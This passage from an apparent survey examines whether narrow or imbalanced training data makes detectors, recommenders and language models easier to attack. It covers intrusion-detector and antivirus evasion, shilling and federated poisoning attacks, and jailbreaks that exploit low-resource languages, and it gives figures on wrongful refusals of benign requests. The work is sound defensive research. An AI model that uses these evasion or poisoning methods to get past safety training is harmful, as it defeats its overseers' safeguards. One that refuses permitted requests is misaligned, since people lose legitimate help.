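| Original | 100% | 56–66% | 41–71% |
| More varied computers | 97–100% | 61–78% | 66–75% |
| More varied behaviour as well | 88–97% | 92–95% | 93–96% |

The last column shows the effect of SYMPROD, a form of synthetic oversampling that balances the classes by generating artificial examples of the rare one from existing ones. Averaged over the four models, it added one or two points for the first two datasets and less than one for the third. Collecting more data in the original way also helped less than changing what was collected. Doubling the amount of data collected in the original way at each round gave 51% to 57% at first and 67% to 82% in the second round.

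Flood's results suggest why oversampling does so little. SMOTE, the best-known oversampling method, places new examples on the lines between existing ones. Of the 11 Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017, 8 (72.7%) have the same total length of 7,920 bytes. After SMOTE, the share was 71.4%. Network faults had caused the variation in the other three flows. Once Flood corrected for these faults, all flows had the same length with or without SMOTE, because interpolating between identical examples produces more copies.

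New variety can come from generating new traffic or altering existing flows. Flood generated traffic from flooding attacks under 60 combinations of page size and connection speed. In the most repetitive cluster of flows, the share of near-identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%. Yan and colleagues altered existing flows, first imitating the effects of different networks, then combining the broad trend in one flow's packet sizes with the rapid fluctuations in another's.

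This raised the F1 of one network by more than 50 points on traffic from servers and a tool absent from its training data. On real traffic recorded a week or more after the training data, the same network gained only 0.2 points in one dataset and 1.2 in the other. Other detectors gained more, but the large improvements on testbed traffic poorly predict how much varied training data will help on real traffic.

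### Deliberate evasion of flow detectors

These tests all changed the network, the data or the features, but none involved an attacker. One experiment by Beltiukov and colleagues came closer to an attack by replacing the password-guessing program Patator with Hydra, another free program. The average F1 fell to about 85%, and this time the models missed more attacks instead of raising more false alarms. Training on both programs brought F1 back above 90%. An attacker can switch programs without knowing anything about the detector, so this weakness takes almost no effort to exploit. But the researchers tried only one replacement and did not search for the program that would best evade detection.

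An optimised attack has to respect the limits of real traffic. For example, the byte counts in a flow must be consistent, and the altered connection must still cause harm. Flood re-examined AJSMA, a published attack that uses a network's gradients to alter flows in UNSW-NB15 while obeying a set of such constraints. The attack always fooled the network whose gradients it used. The same altered flows fooled other neural networks 79% of the time and decision trees 17%.

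Flood then tried a much simpler attack, which set the protocol to UDP and the time-to-live values to those of benign traffic. It used no gradients and fooled every model every time. The models had learned a cue that the testbed created, and anyone who knew the cue could reverse their predictions. Of these studies, this one most directly links narrow data to successful evasion.

The change is still made to a row of numbers rather than to network traffic. An attacker can easily set a time-to-live value, but many attacks rely on TCP, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open, and would stop working over UDP. AJSMA's constraints allow the switch from TCP to UDP, and Flood adopted them to make the comparison fair. The perfect success rate therefore shows how fragile the classifiers are, but it doesn't measure how often a working attack would evade them.

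In another test, Flood changed only features that the attacker controls. A random forest had separated password guessing from benign web traffic almost perfectly in the ISCX 2012 dataset, mainly by the number of bytes sent each way. Its F1 fell quickly as Flood added bytes, although extra bytes do not interfere with password guessing. In later chapters of the thesis, Flood uses such weaknesses to build complete packet sequences, which in some cases evade detection more often than standard attacks on the flow features.

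Flood also specified rules that valid traffic must follow and trained neural networks to satisfy them under attack, which improved accuracy on other datasets by more than 35%. For images, adversarial training often made neural networks rely more on shortcuts, so which changes the training defends against seems to matter. Flood's rules describe what could plausibly change because of an attacker or a different computer network.

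None of these experiments compares how often attackers succeed with rare and with common attack classes, or against the same detector before and after rebalancing, so they offer no counterpart to the comparisons on long-tailed image datasets. Beltiukov and colleagues measured gains from oversampling when a model was moved to another network, but those gains do not show whether oversampling helps against an attacker who adapts.

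### Malware detectors

Attacks on malware detectors are easier to verify, because running the altered file shows whether it still works. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber described how to evade the machine-learning model in an antivirus product from Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary. They found that the model was strongly biased towards a popular video game. When they appended text from the game's program files to known malware, the model classified most of the altered files they tested as safe. The added text was never executed, so the malware worked as before.

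An attacker could add the benign-looking features easily and without any drawback, which made the shortcut exploitable. These features also outweighed clear signs of malice elsewhere in the file. Cylance replied that the method was not a universal bypass and affected only one component of the product. It then changed the model and removed some of the most easily manipulated features.

Public accounts of the case do not show whether skewed training data caused the bias, because they include no comparison with a model trained on other data. A detector trained on few games may give too much weight to their features, but engineers may also deliberately favour a program to stop false alarms about it.

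Newer public datasets make such comparisons easier, though they have not yet provided one. EMBER2024, released in 2025, covers more than three million files in six formats. It includes a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products missed at first. Classifiers do worse on these than on the ordinary test files, as expected, since the files were chosen because they had escaped detection. Some may have been deliberately disguised and others may simply have been new, so the lower scores do not show whether rarity in the training data made the files harder to detect.

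### How class ratio and time order distort test scores

The proportion of attacks in a test set can change a detector's score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign ones.

| Malicious share of test files | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

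A detector can therefore score well on a balanced test set and still raise far too many false alarms in use. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend realistic proportions for testing but roughly balanced data for training. A boundary that suits balanced data raises more false alarms, as in the bell-curve example, so the threshold has to be adjusted after training unless missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms.

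Random splits can also distort results by ignoring time order. A detector may be trained on malware from June and tested on its predecessor from March, although a real detector cannot train on malware that does not exist yet. To prevent this and unrealistic proportions of malware, *TESSERACT*, a 2019 study of Android malware by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, required every training file to be older than every test file, benign and malicious files to come from the same period, and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. Published detectors with excellent scores did markedly worse under these rules, and their performance declined further as the test files became newer.

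In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including unrepresentative data and the use of information that would not be available in practice. Every paper had at least three of them.

### Natural change and the attacker's part in it

A decline in a detector's score over time is hard to classify as either brittleness or adversarial vulnerability. Software changes for many reasons, but malware authors also rewrite their programs because detectors have begun to catch them. A test on newer malware combines both effects in one score, though the type of error gives a clue to which is present. The campus models mostly raised false alarms on the cloud network, which inconvenience the defender without letting anyone in, but they missed attacks when the attack tool changed.

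Most of the evidence from network traffic concerns brittleness. The three-packet string, LUCID's reliance on window sizes and the campus time-to-live value show that models learned traces of how a laboratory had collected its data. Each cue also suggests a way to attack the model, but the researchers who found them did not send altered, working attacks past a deployed detector. Flood's change of protocol shows that an attacker could, in theory, reverse a classifier's outputs. In the antivirus case, working malware evaded a commercial model, but the case does not show that imbalanced or narrow data made this possible.

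An experiment could test whether imbalanced or narrow training data makes detectors easier to evade. It would train one detector on the original data, one on rebalanced data and one on more varied data, then have the same attacker alter working attacks of every class to evade each detector. Testbeds like the one Beltiukov and colleagues built can already produce the training data and run the altered attacks.

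## Evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like items such as films, products or restaurants, and shows the user the highest-scoring ones. Anyone who can open an account can add to its training data, so most research on attacking recommenders is about poisoning. Researchers have run the same poisoning attacks on many datasets that differ in imbalance, a comparison missing from the intrusion detection literature.

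### Scores from user and item vectors

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's tastes from the choices of other users and needs no description of the items. Its best-known form, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

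| User | Hit film (1, 1) | Thriller (1.5, 0) | Romance (0, 1.5) | Obscure film (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ben (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Cleo (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ana's score for the thriller, for example, is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0 = 3. The numbers have no preassigned meaning, but here the first happens to match a taste for suspense and the second a taste for romance. Recommenders normally leave out items the user has already chosen, so if Ana has seen the thriller and Cleo the romance, the system next recommends the hit to all three users.

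Training starts from small random vectors and moves them so that the items a user chose score higher than the items they did not. With cross-entropy loss, each choice moves the item's vector by

step size × error × user's vector

where the error is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that choice. An item's vector therefore drifts towards the vectors of the people who chose it, and a user's vector drifts towards the items they chose.

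### Popular items and active users

A film receives one of these pulls per viewer in each pass through the data, so a film with 1,000 viewers receives 500 times as many as a film with two. Large differences in popularity are normal. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) found that the most popular 15% of items accounted for more than half of all interactions in two datasets, one of film ratings and one of digital music on Amazon.

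Ratings are spread unevenly across both items and users. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every user or item has the same number of ratings and 1 when a single one has them all. In samples from MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, the coefficient averaged 0.74 for items and 0.55 for users.

This imbalance produces popularity bias, the tendency to give popular items high scores for most users, even those whose choices give little sign that they would like them. A popular item's vector must score well with many different users, so it suits nearly everyone moderately well, like the hit in the table. A rare item's vector stays near its small starting values, so it scores close to zero for everyone.

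### Fake user profiles

Shilling is the injection of fake user profiles into a recommender's training data. An attacker may do this to push an item up users' lists or pull a competitor's down. A typical profile gives the target the highest or lowest rating and also rates other items, some of them only to make the account look ordinary. These other items are random in a random attack and include popular items in a bandwagon attack. Merra cites experiments in which fake profiles amounting to around 3% were enough to shift predictions by up to 30%.

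Suppose an attacker tries to promote the obscure film by creating fake accounts that choose both it and the hit. Training moves the fake users' vectors towards the hit's, in the direction (1, 1), and this pulls the obscure film's vector the same way. If the film's vector moves by 1.2 in both positions, to (1.3, 1.2), its scores become 2.6 for Ana, 2.5 for Ben and 2.4 for Cleo, and it beats the hit for all three. If the fake accounts had chosen the romance instead of the hit, the film might have ended up at (0.1, 1.2), with scores of 0.2, 1.3 and 2.4, and it would beat the hit only for Cleo.

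Profiles that include popular items reach many people because most real users have chosen at least one of those items. In MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that 62% of users had rated a single popular film and 98% had rated at least one of ten popular films.

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested random and bandwagon attacks on three datasets and two recommenders, matrix factorisation and LightGCN. LightGCN is a neural network that passes information along the links between users and items. In five of the six combinations, the bandwagon attack put its target in the top 50 of two to five times as many users as the random attack did. It reached slightly fewer users than the random attack in the sixth, which was matrix factorisation on a record of places people visited. Using popular items therefore usually helps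 the attacker, though this comparison varies the attack and not the imbalance of the data.

### The same attacks on 1,800 datasets

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, varied the data instead. They drew 600 random samples from each of three large datasets: MovieLens, business ratings from Yelp, and music listening records from Last.fm. Each sample had 100 to 2,500 users and 100 to 2,500 items, and they kept only samples within a set range of density, the share of user–item pairs that have a rating.

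On every sample they ran six types of shilling attack, each at three sizes, against three recommenders, for a total of 97,200 simulations. The recommenders were matrix factorisation and two nearest-neighbour methods, one of which predicts a rating from users with similar ratings and the other from items with similar ratings. They measured how much each attack raised the share of users who saw a target item among their top ten recommendations.

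They fitted a linear regression of that increase on six properties of the sample: density, the number of users times the number of items, users per item, the two Gini coefficients, and the standard deviation of the ratings. Merra's thesis contains the same study, with full results for attacks in which the fake profiles equal 1% of the users. The table converts its coefficients for the bandwagon attack into percentage points, using all 1,800 samples together.

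| Change in the data, other properties equal | Similar users | Similar items | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density doubles | −22 | −18 | −10 |
| Users × items doubles | −6 | −4 | No clear effect |
| Users per item doubles | +5 | +3 | +7 |
| Gini coefficient of items rises by 0.1 | +7 | +5 | No clear effect |
| Gini coefficient of users rises by 0.1 | +6 | No clear effect | +3 |
| Spread of ratings rises by 0.1 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
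| Share of variance explained | 83% | 82% | 85% |

Attacks were most effective on sparse data. According to Merra, more genuine ratings make the similarities between users more accurate, so a few fake profiles distort them less. A sparse dataset is narrow in the sense used above for other models, because most pairs of users and items have no rating.

The effect of concentration on popular items is less consistent. In separate regressions for each dataset, raising the Gini coefficient of items by 0.1 added about 18 points to the bandwagon attack's success against both nearest-neighbour methods on Last.fm, but had no clear effect on MovieLens or Yelp. Against matrix factorisation, the same increase added 13 points on Last.fm and subtracted 13 on Yelp, so the two effects cancel in the pooled figure. Merra concludes that the effects of data properties are not specific to one domain, which fits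 the results for density but not those for imbalance among items.

The shares of variance in the table also overstate how much the six properties explain, because the pooled regression includes a separate term for each dataset. For example, when the recommender relied on similar users, the bandwagon attack was 43 points more successful on Yelp than on MovieLens before accounting for the properties. The regressions for single datasets have no such term and explain between 66% and 91% of the variance across all attacks and recommenders.

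The average bandwagon attack against the similar-users method added between 18 and 72 percentage points to the share of users who saw the target, depending on the dataset. Effects this large probably do not carry over to a large service, where a target has far more rivals than in a sample with a few hundred items. On three datasets with more than 36,000 items each, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that attacks put a target in front of fewer than 2% of users, even with no defense and with lists of 50 items instead of ten.

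### Users whose data the model fits closely

The regression compares whole datasets, but an attack affects only some users within a dataset. Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose five unpopular target items that were in nobody's top 50 recommendations before the attack, and counted a user as affected if any of them entered that user's top 50 afterwards. They checked ten times during training. Most users were never affected, almost none were affected at every check, and most of those affected at some point changed status several times. A fixed trait, such as how many items a person has rated, therefore cannot fully explain which users are vulnerable.

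The researchers suspected that vulnerability depends on how closely the model fits a user's data at a given moment. They measured fit by each user's training loss, which is low when the model reproduces the user's recorded choices well. They then grouped users by loss and calculated the share affected in each group. The share fell as loss rose, so the users whose data the model fit best were the most likely to be affected. The published plot covers LightGCN on Gowalla, the record of places visited.

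They attribute this to fake profiles, which create a false link between the attacker's target and items that real people chose. A model that fits a person's history in detail also picks up the false link. In one example, the cosine similarity (agreement in direction, with a maximum of 1) between a user's vector and the target's was 0.76 for a user with low loss and 0.53 for a user with high loss.

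The attack worked best where the model had learned the training data most thoroughly, because the attacker had altered those data. This contradicts one premise of the causal claim, that attacks exploit inputs with few training examples, as evasion attacks do.

However, the analysis of vulnerability uses only training loss, and a low training loss doesn't by itself show overfitting. An overfitted model does much better on a user's training data than on choices held back for testing. A model can fit someone with mainstream tastes easily without overfitting, and that person also shares more items with fake profiles full of popular ones. Mainstream taste could therefore produce both the low loss and the vulnerability.

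A defence built on the finding provides some evidence beyond the correlation. The existing method, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), perturbs the user and item vectors during training. With Θ for all the vectors, L for the loss and Δ for the perturbation, it minimises

L(Θ) + λ × max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(Θ + Δ)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. APR uses the same limit ε for everyone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead vary it, with the aim of giving larger perturbations to users with lower loss, and call the result vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT). The table shows the percentage of users who saw a given target in their top 50 after a bandwagon attack.

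| Dataset and recommender | No defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.101% |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.639% | 0.332% | 0.259% |
| Yelp, matrix factorisation | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.040% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 1.286% | 1.052% | 0.694% |
| MIND (news), matrix factorisation | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.032% |
| MIND (news), LightGCN | 0.149% | 0.091% | 0.065% |

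On Yelp with LightGCN, the attack reached about 410 of 31,668 users without a defence and about 220 with VAT. Across four kinds of attack, VAT cut the success rate by an average of 21.5% relative to the best rival defence in each case. It also improved ordinary recommendations by an average of 12.4% relative to no defence. An attack adapted to VAT did only slightly better than the original, reaching 0.033% of Gowalla users instead of 0.028%.

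These results support the explanation only if VAT gives larger perturbations to users with low loss, but the formula in the paper gives them smaller ones. It multiplies the perturbation limit by σ(M / (ℓ − M)), where ℓ is the user's loss, M is the average loss and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A user with half the average loss gets a factor of 0.12, and a user with one and a half times the average gets 0.88. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, VAT's success is not evidence that close fit causes vulnerability.

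### Rare items in federated systems

A federated recommender keeps each person's history and user vector on their own device. In each round of training, a server sends the item vectors to a random group of devices. Each device calculates changes to the vectors of the items in its own training data, and the server adds up the changes. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send back any changes they like, but cannot see anyone else's data.

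PIECK, an attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues, exploits item popularity. It first identifies popular items by tracking how much each item's vector changes between rounds. Popular items' vectors change more, and for longer, because so many devices train them. One version of PIECK then moves the target item's vector towards those of the popular items. The other uses the popular items' vectors in place of the hidden user vectors and raises the target's score for them. This substitution works because the vectors of popular items and users end up with similar distributions.

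When the attacker controlled 5% of devices and the recommender used matrix factorisation, the second version of the attack raised the share of users who saw the target item in their top ten from 0.2% to 93% on MovieLens-100K and from 0.1% to 72% on the Amazon music data. When a neural network calculated the scores, both versions put the item in the top ten for 100% of users on all three datasets. The accuracy of other recommendations hardly changed, so monitoring their quality would not have revealed the attack.

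The attack weakened when it imitated too many items. The first version lost much of its effect beyond about 50 items and the second beyond about 250, because the additional items were not popular.

The second advantage is that few honest users train a rare item. If a share m of devices is malicious and a share p of honest devices has the item in its training data, the expected share of malicious updates for that item is

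m / ((1 − m) × p + m)

| Honest devices that train the item | Malicious share of its updates, with m = 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% |

A common defence takes the median of the updates for each number in a vector, which fails once most updates are malicious. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that such defences cannot work for rare items, but their argument about the median assumes that half of all devices are malicious. If 5% are malicious, the median works even when only 5.3% of honest devices train the item.

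Even unpopular items can pass that threshold, because each device trains on the items its user chose plus an equal number picked at random from the rest. In MovieLens-100K, 943 users rated an average of about 106 of the 1,682 films. A film that a typical user has not rated therefore has about a 7% chance (106/1,576) of being in that user's training data, which keeps the expected malicious share at roughly 44%.

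The measured results fit this calculation. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six existing defences. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K, three of them, including the median, cut PIECK's reach from 93% to about 0.1% or less, although the paper describes existing defences as ineffective. These three lowered recommendation accuracy by 2 to 6 points. All six failed completely with the neural version.

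The paper also proposes a defence in which honest devices blur the difference between popular and unpopular items during training, and separate users' vectors from those of popular items. Together, the two changes reduced the reach of both versions of PIECK to about 1% or less. Blurring alone cut the first version's reach from 87% to 26% and the second's from 93% to zero, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

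This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that the attack fails when a popularity pattern is removed. But the combined defence also stopped an older attack that does not imitate popular items, so hiding popularity cannot be the only reason the defence works.

### When popular items are easier to manipulate

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, came to the opposite conclusion about which items are vulnerable. They attacked a film recommender based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant text and passes it to a language model. The recommender turns each film's text into a vector, represents each user by the average vector of the films they have watched, and retrieves the films whose vectors are closest to that average. A language model then reorders the list.

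Their attacker could edit only the films' tags, and tried to promote rare films and demote popular ones. To demote a popular film, the attacker added tags that were more frequent among rare films but still suited the film in question. For each candidate tag, the attacker calculated

log(frequency in the opposite popularity class / frequency in the film's own class) × similarity between tag and film

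and picked the tags with the highest values. The more successful strategy took its candidates from similar films.

Before the attack, the retrieved list contained a relevant popular film in 32.3% of cases, and adding five tags per film reduced this to 28.1%. The attack was meant to raise the figure for rare films but lowered it from 9.1% to 4.5%. A second strategy, which took tags for all films from one common pool, backfired for popular films, raising their figure to as much as 43.8%.

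The dataset had only 365 users, and the results for rare films rest on very few cases. The percentages are consistent with a fall from six hits to three in a group of 66. The attack therefore failed to promote rare films, but the results don't show that it harmed them. The attack had its clearest effect after a language model had written a description and tags for every film. Altering one tag per film then cut the figure for popular films from 37.5% to 19.8%. Nazary and colleagues propose such generated text as a partial defence, but it made the attack on popular films more effective.

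The attackers in Poison-RAG and PIECK have different goals and can change different things. In PIECK, the attacker only promotes items and changes the target's vector directly. A rare item is an easy target because few honest updates oppose the malicious ones. In Poison-RAG, the vector comes from text, so having few viewers doesn't make a film less protected. The attacker can move a rare film's vector only as far as a few plausible tags allow, and the film has to overtake many others before any user sees it. A popular film already appears on many lists, so a small move can be enough to remove it.

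The result seems to change when attackers can edit more of the text. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) describes attacks that reword an item's text, for example by making it more emotional or borrowing phrases from similar items. These small changes could make rare items more visible and popular ones less visible. Rare items may therefore have resisted attack in Poison-RAG more because tag editing is a weak method than because of any property of the items.

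### Adversarial training and popularity bias

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but it often improves recommenders. On Gowalla, the top 20 recommendations from matrix factorisation included 11.4% of the items that users later chose, and adversarial training with APR raised this to 13.1%. Adversarial training for images perturbs the input, which an attacker can also alter when the model is in use, whereas APR perturbs the learned vectors, which nobody perturbs at test time.

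Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, offer a theory of the improvement. They study a recommender with a single item, which each user rates 1 or −1. Each user's vector comes from a normal distribution whose mean is the user's rating times a fixed vector. The item's vector starts as the average of the users' vectors, each multiplied by that user's rating. The model predicts 1 if the dot product of the user's and item's vectors is positive.

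After some ordinary training, one further pass of adversarial training provably leaves a lower error than one further pass of ordinary training, whether or not the data contains fake users. This holds when the perturbation stays below a limit that depends on the length of the user's vector, and the noise in the vectors is small.

The update for a single user shows where the advantage comes from. With step size η, user vector u and item vector v, adversarial training replaces u with

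(1 − ηλε/‖u‖) × u + η(1 + λ) × r × v

Ordinary training is the same with λ set to zero. The perturbation shrinks the old vector slightly, much as weight decay does, and the extra loss term makes the pull towards the correct answer 1 + λ times as strong. If λ is 1, η is 0.01, ε is 0.5 and the user's vector has length 5, the vector shrinks by 0.1% while the pull doubles. So most of the advantage in one pass comes from a larger step, which a higher learning rate would also provide. The theorem does not explain why a fully trained model should end up better.

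Regularisation is a more likely reason for the measured gains. Gowalla averages only 34 interactions per user, so a model can easily fit noise in the data. Perturbing the vectors during training discourages solutions that depend on the vectors' exact values. This would also explain why VAT improved recommendations for some users whom no attack had affected.

Training a model to resist perturbed vectors does not always protect it against fake profiles. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, APR reduced the success of one optimised attack from 0.20% to 0.03% of users, but three other attacks, including the bandwagon attack, were more successful with APR than with no defence.

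Zhang, Cao and colleagues therefore also vary the size of the perturbation, making it larger for users with longer vectors. Their method, PamaCF, reduced the bandwagon attack's reach on Gowalla to 0.064%, compared with 0.101% for VAT and 0.120% with no defence. It also raised the share of later choices in the top 20 to 13.5%. PamaCF does not directly use a user's loss, so its success weakens the case that a defence must target close fit. But longer vectors produce larger scores and often lower loss, so the method may still protect many of the users with the closest fit.

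Adversarial training may also have a cost for rare items, as it does for rare classes of images. Merra examines how it can amplify popularity bias, comparing the updates that popular and rare items receive before and after adversarial training begins. The loss function that APR uses suggests one way this could happen. It compares an item the user chose with one they did not, and the size of the update depends on the difference d between their scores:

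update ∝ 1 / (1 + exp(d))

When d is 5, the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and the update has size 0.007. If a perturbation cuts d to 3, the size rises sevenfold, to 0.047. For a pair with equal scores, the same reduction of 2 raises the size from 0.50 to 0.88, less than double. Adversarial training thus enlarges updates proportionally more for pairs that the model already ranks well. Popular items are the chosen item in most such pairs, so they receive further updates that rare items do not.

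The usual accuracy figures would not reveal this drawback, because they measure how many held-out choices a model recovers. Most of those choices are popular items too, so a model can score higher by recommending popular items more often. Part of the gains reported for APR, VAT and PamaCF could come from this effect, since they are averages over popular and rare items together.

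## Language models: narrow safety training and rare phrases

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, mostly from the web, that spans many languages, formats and subjects. Safety training then teaches it to decline harmful requests, using far fewer and less varied examples, largely in a few languages. These examples therefore cover a narrower range of requests than the model can follow.

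Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that this mismatch explains many jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to avoid. A model can carry out a request in an unusual form because pretraining covered that form, but it may never have learned to refuse harmful requests written that way. They called this "mismatched generalization" and used it, along with a second idea discussed below, to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested. *SG-Bench* (2024) later argued, similarly, that safety training mostly covers requests to write something and cannot include every type of prompt users will send.

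Attack success rates from 2023 no longer describe the leading systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan tried to extract answers to 200 harmful or dual-use queries from Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information for two, both dual-use. But Fable 5.1 runs with separate classifiers that block some requests, so this result does not show that the model's own refusals now generalise as well as its abilities.

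### Refusal rates across languages

A simple way to test the hypothesis is to give a model the same request in many languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) did this with three open models and 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

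| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

In the seven languages between these groups, the average was 78.9%. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. The requests were plain translations with no attempt at evasion, so this is a failure on rare cases, though an attacker can exploit it by choosing the language.

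The comparison has a weakness as a test of narrow safety data, because Common Crawl shares indicate how much pretraining text a language has, and languages with little pretraining text probably have few safety examples too. Models are also less capable in these languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.48 in English and averaged 2.67 in low-resource languages, while a 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.80 and 4.01. The larger model fits the idea of Wei and colleagues better, because it stays competent in languages where refusals tend to weaken. The smaller model may answer a harmful request in these languages without giving much help.

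Government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps between languages in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in ten languages and had people judge whether each response was acceptable. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreak attempts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Scarce data cannot explain why English did worse than other languages on privacy, where it trailed the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The institutes ran most tests only once, and translation quality varied.

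Differences between widely used languages seem to be small in Anthropic's models. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% and minimal differences between seven languages. The topic mattered far more, since the model failed on over a quarter of harmful requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances. All seven languages are high- or medium-resource under the definition Aziz and colleagues use, so this result does not conflict with theirs. The later card for Fable 5.1 covers the same seven languages but reports only a combined rate.

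Some of the measured gap between languages may come from the graders. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared ten African languages with English translations of the same prompts. With a standard evaluator, models refused few unsafe requests in most of the African languages and more in English. Measured refusal rates in the African languages were higher with a second evaluator, trained for the project, possibly because it could process longer responses without cutting them off.

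### Detecting harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because its activations, the internal numbers computed for each input, don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because they do but the model still doesn't refuse. To test this, Aziz and colleagues averaged the models' activations for harmful and for harmless requests in the high-resource languages. They then scored each request by how far its activations lay along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time.

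However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the models' threshold for refusal. This resembles the bell-curve example, in which two classes can still be told apart but the boundary is in the wrong place for one of them. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold.

Aziz and colleagues then used a similar classifier to adjust the activations while the model wrote its answer. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. For Qwen and Gemma, the method helped even when they set the threshold using only high-resource languages, so a lack of examples in the target language cannot be the whole explanation. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out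 that an earlier study found one refusal signal shared by 14 languages, but only one of those languages was truly low-resource.

A rival explanation is that safety training changes only surface behaviour, perhaps teaching a model how to begin a refusal without changing what it does once it has started to answer. The related second idea in *Jailbroken*, "competing objectives", is that pretraining and instruction-following can conflict with safety training. Once a model has begun a helpful reply, its pretraining strongly favours continuing it. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve this problem, because it comes from the training objective.

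In some recent failures, models seem to refuse only superficially. When Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about illegal substances, it tended to decline the explicit request and then supply related practical details. Vij and colleagues saw warnings followed by harmful content in several languages, including English, which presumably has the most safety data.

A controlled experiment could test whether refusals fail because the safety data are narrow or because refusing is only a surface habit. Researchers would train two copies of a model with the same method and number of safety examples, but spread one copy's examples over many more languages and formats. If narrow data cause the failures, that copy should refuse more reliably in languages and formats neither copy saw in safety training. If refusals are only a surface habit, both copies should fail under pressure even on English requests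 like those in their training, and changing the training method should help more than adding variety.

### The cost in wrongful refusals

A model that refused everything would have no refusal gap, so any improvement has to be weighed against how often the model refuses benign requests. Anthropic measured both rates with and without the system prompt, the instructions that its claude.ai website adds to each conversation. In the table, "harmless" is the share of harmful requests that the model handled without assisting the harm, and "wrongful" is the share of benign requests that it refused.

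| Model | Harmless, no system prompt | Wrongful, no system prompt | Harmless, claude.ai | Wrongful, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

The system prompt increased both rates for every model. It cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% without further training, so the model was already able to decline most of those requests. The trade-off is less clear between models. Sonnet 5 refused benign requests most often but was not the safest in either setting.

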